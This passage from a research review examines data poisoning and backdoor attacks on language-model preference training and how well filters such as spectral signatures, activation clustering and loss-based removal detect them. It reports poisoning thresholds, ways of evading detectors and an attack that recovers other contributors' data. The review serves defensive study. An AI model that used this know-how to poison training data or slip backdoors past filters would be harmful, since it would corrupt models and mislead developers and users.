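A decisive experiment would combine true labels, human scoring and repeated updates. Researchers could start with real users' preference pairs and have several people check a random sample of 5,000. The checkers would sort the pairs into those with correct labels, those with reversed labels, those with two bad responses and those on which people really disagree. The results would show each filter's precision and recall, and whose labels it removed.

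The researchers would then train the same starting model in six ways: on all the data with ordinary DPO, on all the data with a robust loss, after removing pairs by majority vote, after reversing the labels of those pairs instead, after relabelling part of the data, and after removing an equal number of pairs at random. Each version would answer new prompts from users, whose reactions would supply the next round of data. After 1, 5, 10 and 20 updates, people who took no part in the filtering would compare the answers, and programs would check any tasks with a verifiable result. Separate runs should vary the number of examples while holding their accuracy fixed. Kongsilp proposes a similar test, which judges the model against the true outcome but gives it only two lessons a day.

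If reversal worked best on the pairs people had confirmed as reversed and badly on the rest, the dispute would mostly be about the detector's precision. If random removal did nearly as well as the committee, much of the apparent benefit of cleaning would have another cause. If the robust loss matched removal after one update but was worse by the twentieth update, a developer who retrains every few hours would have more reason to filter than one who retrains once a year.

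Testing six methods over 20 updates, with three repetitions, would require 360 training runs. Yeh and Li's runs each took less than three and a half hours on four processors. At that rate, the training would take about 52 days on one such machine. Collecting fresh feedback and human comparisons for every version would probably cost much more.

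## How well filters catch deliberate poisoning

An attacker can choose poison that a filter is likely to miss, as the simulated trolls did by submitting texts that were hard to recognise as unsafe. Security researchers have designed detectors specifically for poison, and most look for unusual examples, whether or not the labels seem wrong.

### Looking for outliers

An anomaly detector removes examples that differ too much from the rest. It can compare the texts directly, for example by counting rare words, or compare their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This method assumes that poison must differ from ordinary data somehow, or it would not change the model.

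Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters on programs that sort texts into two classes. Each filter learns what is normal from all the data, including any poison, and gives every example a score for strangeness. The developer then removes the strangest examples, such as the top 5% of each class, and trains on the rest. The filters differ in what they count as strange:

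| Filter | Removes examples that |
|---|---|
| Distance | lie far from the average of their class |
| Slab | lie far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
| Loss | a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Subspace | don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | lie far from their fifth-closest neighbour |

The loss filter works much like reward-gap filtering, since a pair with a very negative gap also has a high loss.

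The filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried, none of which took filters into account. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew the filters, the training method, the clean data and the test questions, and who could add poison equal to 3% of the data. With the filters in place, a spam detector's error rate rose from 3% to 24%, and a film-review classifier's rose from 12% to 29%.

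In experiments by Koh and colleagues, poisoned examples did not need to have a high loss in the trained model, so a filter that removes high-loss examples, or a robust loss that gives them less weight, may miss them. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors suit errors that arise independently, such as natural noise, whereas an attacker can plan all the poisoned examples together. The experiments used only simple linear classifiers and automatic filters, and a person reading the examples might have noticed some of the poison.

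### Looking inside the trained model

A backdoor may be easier to see in a model's activations than in the text, because the model has learned to treat the trigger as an important clue. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) proposed a detector that uses this idea:

1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the model's internal representation of every example with a given label, and subtract the average for that label.
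3. Find the direction in which the remaining differences are largest.
4. Score each example by its squared distance along that direction, remove the examples with the highest scores, and retrain.

The method often removed all the poison from image datasets. After retraining, the error rate on images containing the trigger was within one percentage point of a cleanly trained network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process computer code.

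The method works only if the poison produces the largest differences. Suppose a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance D from the clean ones, and both groups have a variance of 1 in that direction. The total variance in that direction is:

variance = 1 + ε(1 − ε)D²

With 5% poison and a distance of 6, the variance is about 2.7. If the next most varied direction, which reflects answer length, has a variance of 2, the method picks the right direction. Poisoned examples then score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1. With only 0.5% poison at the same distance, the variance is 1.2. The method then picks the length direction, so the developer removes unusually long and short answers.

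*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from a similar observation. A clean example and a poisoned one may get the same label from the network, but for different reasons, and the difference should show in the last hidden layer. The steps are:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every example.
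2. Separate the examples by label, and compress each list of activations to a few numbers.
3. Split the examples with each label into two groups with k-means, a program that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.
4. Decide whether one of the groups is poison, and remove it if so.

The last step is the hardest because, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two groups whether or not there is any poison. A developer can measure how separate they are with the silhouette score:

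silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is an example's average distance to its own group, and b is its average distance to the other group. If a is 1 and b is 4, the score is 0.75, which suggests two distinct groups. If a rises to 3, the score falls to 0.25. But clean data can also form distinct groups. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many sets of clean images scored as high as sets that included images with triggers. Those triggers were weaknesses that the researchers found in normally trained networks, so the result is only indirect evidence about planted poison.

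All these detectors assume that poison lies far from clean data, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) warns that stronger attacks can break this assumption. Preference data is also harder to filter because the detectors examine one label at a time, and in shuffled pairs the label only records whether the preferred response came first. The developer therefore has to search the whole dataset at once, and the two most distinct groups in it may be programming questions and requests for advice rather than clean and poisoned examples.

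### What one ordinary user can do

The voting attack by Hillel and colleagues requires the least access. One simulated user supplied a tenth of the training examples, and a public preference dataset stood in for everyone else. The researchers trained models with seven billion weights, mainly with KTO, and reported these results:

| What the user promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
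|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Chosen 51–65% of the time, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | Chosen 81% of the time, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Chosen 53% of the time | Present in 60% of answers |

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two statements, so the open-ended results matter more. For false claims, the researchers saw an effect on open-ended answers only in a preliminary test in which 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned. In that test, 16% of the answers repeated the claim. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it.

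When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, they reported an effect of about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They describe this as comparable to the KTO result, but it is much smaller. Even when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

The simulated pipeline had no filter. An outside judge with access to financial data might have rejected the false news, and a security checker might have caught the insecure code, but the researchers didn't test either.

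### Thresholds for DPO and PPO

An attacker who can alter the preference dataset itself, such as a dishonest data supplier, can do more. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.5% of the data, about 212 of 42,537 pairs, to plant a backdoor that made models give harmful answers on many subjects. They contrast this with earlier work by other researchers, in which attacks on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, needed at least 4%.

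The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two methods. To reach 0.5%, the attacker had to choose which pairs to alter by using a copy of the model trained on the clean data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of a Llama model's answers from 1 to 5 when the trigger was present:

| Pairs altered | Random pairs, 2 passes | Chosen pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Chosen pairs, 5 passes |
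|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |

After five passes through the data, altering a selected 0.5% of the pairs had the same effect as altering a random 4%. After two passes, altering the selected pairs had almost no effect. An attacker without inside access therefore needed to alter about as large a share for DPO as for PPO. Inside access matters less for PPO, because choosing pairs in a similar way did not help in the earlier work.

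Attacks without a trigger required altering far more of the data. Even when the attacker chose which pairs to alter, they had to change about 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, measured different thresholds. When they altered random preference pairs and left the earlier fine-tuning data clean, a small model trained with DPO obeyed every harmful request containing the trigger once 2% of the pairs were poisoned. With PPO, even 5% had almost no effect. The studies used different models and measures of success, so neither threshold is a safe limit for developers.

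Poisoning both the fine-tuning data and the preference data was more effective than these figures suggest. Sanderson and colleagues first planted a backdoor in the fine-tuning data, and clean DPO or PPO afterwards seemed to remove it. But when they poisoned about 23 of the 4,500 fine-tuning examples that taught refusal (0.5%), poisoning 1% of the preference pairs was enough for the attack to succeed completely with DPO. With PPO, poisoning both stages worked on the larger models, although poisoning either stage alone did not. The attack failed on the smallest model. A developer who sees a fault disappear after a clean update therefore can't assume that the earlier data was harmless.

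### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether larger models take more poisoned documents to corrupt. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. The attacker could place documents in the training text and aimed to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger appeared.

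About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the required share had stayed the same as for the smallest model, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest.

This result concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, and a harmless trigger behaviour, so it doesn't show that 250 votes would corrupt a chatbot. Souly and colleagues did find a similar pattern in fine-tuning on conversations, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean ones made little difference. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language weakened when training continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on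 how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text.

### When an attacker needs a large share

Some theoretical results seem to contradict these experiments. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied the same simplified form of DPO as in their work on Trim-K, and calculated a minimum number of labels that an attacker has to flip:

flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

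Here g is the slope of the total loss on the clean data at the attacker's target model, and ‖g‖ is its size. Training settles only where the slope is zero, so the flipped labels have to cancel g. Each flip can change the slope by at most 2β, which gives the formula.

Suppose β is 0.1 and there are 100,000 pairs whose slopes at the attacker's target average 0.01. The total slope is 1,000, so the attacker needs at least 5,000 flips, or 5% of the data. With a million similar pairs, the minimum rises to 50,000. A target much closer to the model that clean data would produce, with an average slope of 0.0001, might need only 50 flips among 100,000 pairs. The formula gives only a minimum, and an attack may need many more flips. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who adds new pairs must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset.

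The two kinds of result can both be right. If the attacker wants to change how a model answers common questions, every honest label on those questions counteracts the change, so the attacker needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows. Clean data contains almost nothing about a secret trigger or an invented animal, so adding more of it does little to stop the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, and the 25% that Pathmanathan and colleagues needed without a trigger is also consistent with it. A large dataset therefore protects popular subjects much better than rare ones.

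### Detectors tested on language data

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three kinds of filter on their poisoned preference pairs, using datasets with 5% poison:

- Spectral signatures failed because the poisoned pairs did not stand apart from the clean ones in the model's last layer.
- Grouping pairs by their gradients also failed. The groups that consisted mostly of poison had only one to five pairs each, so removing them would have changed little.
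- Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen the pairs or picked them at random.

Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poison when the attacker had chosen pairs using the model's scores, but it did poorly when the attacker had chosen them at random. A developer would have to know which attack to expect before deciding whether to remove the pairs with the lowest or the highest loss.

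More recent detectors did little better on conversations for fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) tested an attacker who contributes conversations to a shared dataset and later questions the trained model to recover what other people contributed. For one model, with 100 poisoned examples among 5,140, the share of other people's questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%. An attacker limited to ordinary chats with a hosted model raised it to 3.5%.

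The researchers then tried to find the 100 poisoned examples. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tested three text anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, on the questions, the answers and both together, and also had a language model judge each example. The best result for each method was:

| Detector | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
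|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Answers | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| DATE | Questions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| Language model judge | Both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| SIK | Answers | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 score of about 0.02, so only CVDD was clearly useful. The researchers set its cutoff using the true share of poison, which a real developer would not know. Even with that advantage, CVDD would probably not have stopped the attack, because removing 39% of the poison would leave about 61 examples, and in a separate test on the same model, 50 examples were as effective as 100. The poisoned examples were on topic and contained nothing harmful, which helps explain why the judge missed them.

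*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that one kind of poison survived all 11 data-level defences tested, although in most of the experiments the poison made up the entire dataset.

### The value of an imperfect filter

A filter can still make an attack more expensive. If an attack needs T poisoned examples to work and the filter has a recall of R, the attacker has to supply about:

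T / (1 − R)

Suppose an attack needs 200 poisoned labels to get past the filter. With a recall of 39%, the attacker must submit about 330, and with a recall of 90%, 2,000. If each account can contribute only ten labels, the second filter increases the number of accounts needed from 20 to 200. The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the filter. Adapting lowers recall, so a developer who measured it on older attacks would overestimate the protection.

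### The defenders' replies

Most of these tests arguably give the attacker unrealistic advantages. The attacker in the study by Koh and colleagues knew the clean data and the test questions, and the 0.5% threshold for DPO required a trained copy of the model. A different model may be a poor substitute, because the best pairs to alter for Llama had almost no overlap with those for the other two models that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested. Koh and colleagues argue that developers should still prepare for a well-informed attacker, because they can't be sure what an attacker knows. Developers also may not know which questions matter to an attacker with a specific goal, whereas the attacker does.

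Real pipelines also mix feedback from users, paid raters and other models, and can limit how much any one account or subject contributes. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, limits are the stronger defence, because adding clean data helps little. Mixing sources does help when several sources cover the same subject, since honest labels can then outweigh false ones.

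A third reply is to stop using preference labels wherever possible. Sanderson and colleagues point out that some reinforcement learning scores answers with a program, for instance by checking a sum or running code, so there is no preference label for an attacker to corrupt. An attacker could still poison the data from earlier stages or exploit an error in the checking program, and a program can't check most preferences.

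Release tests and rollback can limit the damage when a filter fails, but they offer little protection against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

### Missing evidence from real deployments

None of these experiments involved an attack on a live feedback system. Hillel and colleagues used open models, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine. They told major developers about their attack but don't report how the developers responded.

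To estimate the risk, outsiders would need to know how many votes one person can get into a training set, what share of feedback the developer removes as malicious, and how much poison survives the later stages of training. A count of the attacks a developer has caught would not be enough, because it leaves out the ones the filters missed.

To measure recall directly, a developer could have staff open ordinary accounts and submit harmless false claims about an invented subject, keeping a private record of every vote. Staff could then count how many of these votes pass each filter, train a model that they do not release, and check whether it repeats the claims. Repeating the test with staff who know how the filters work would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy.
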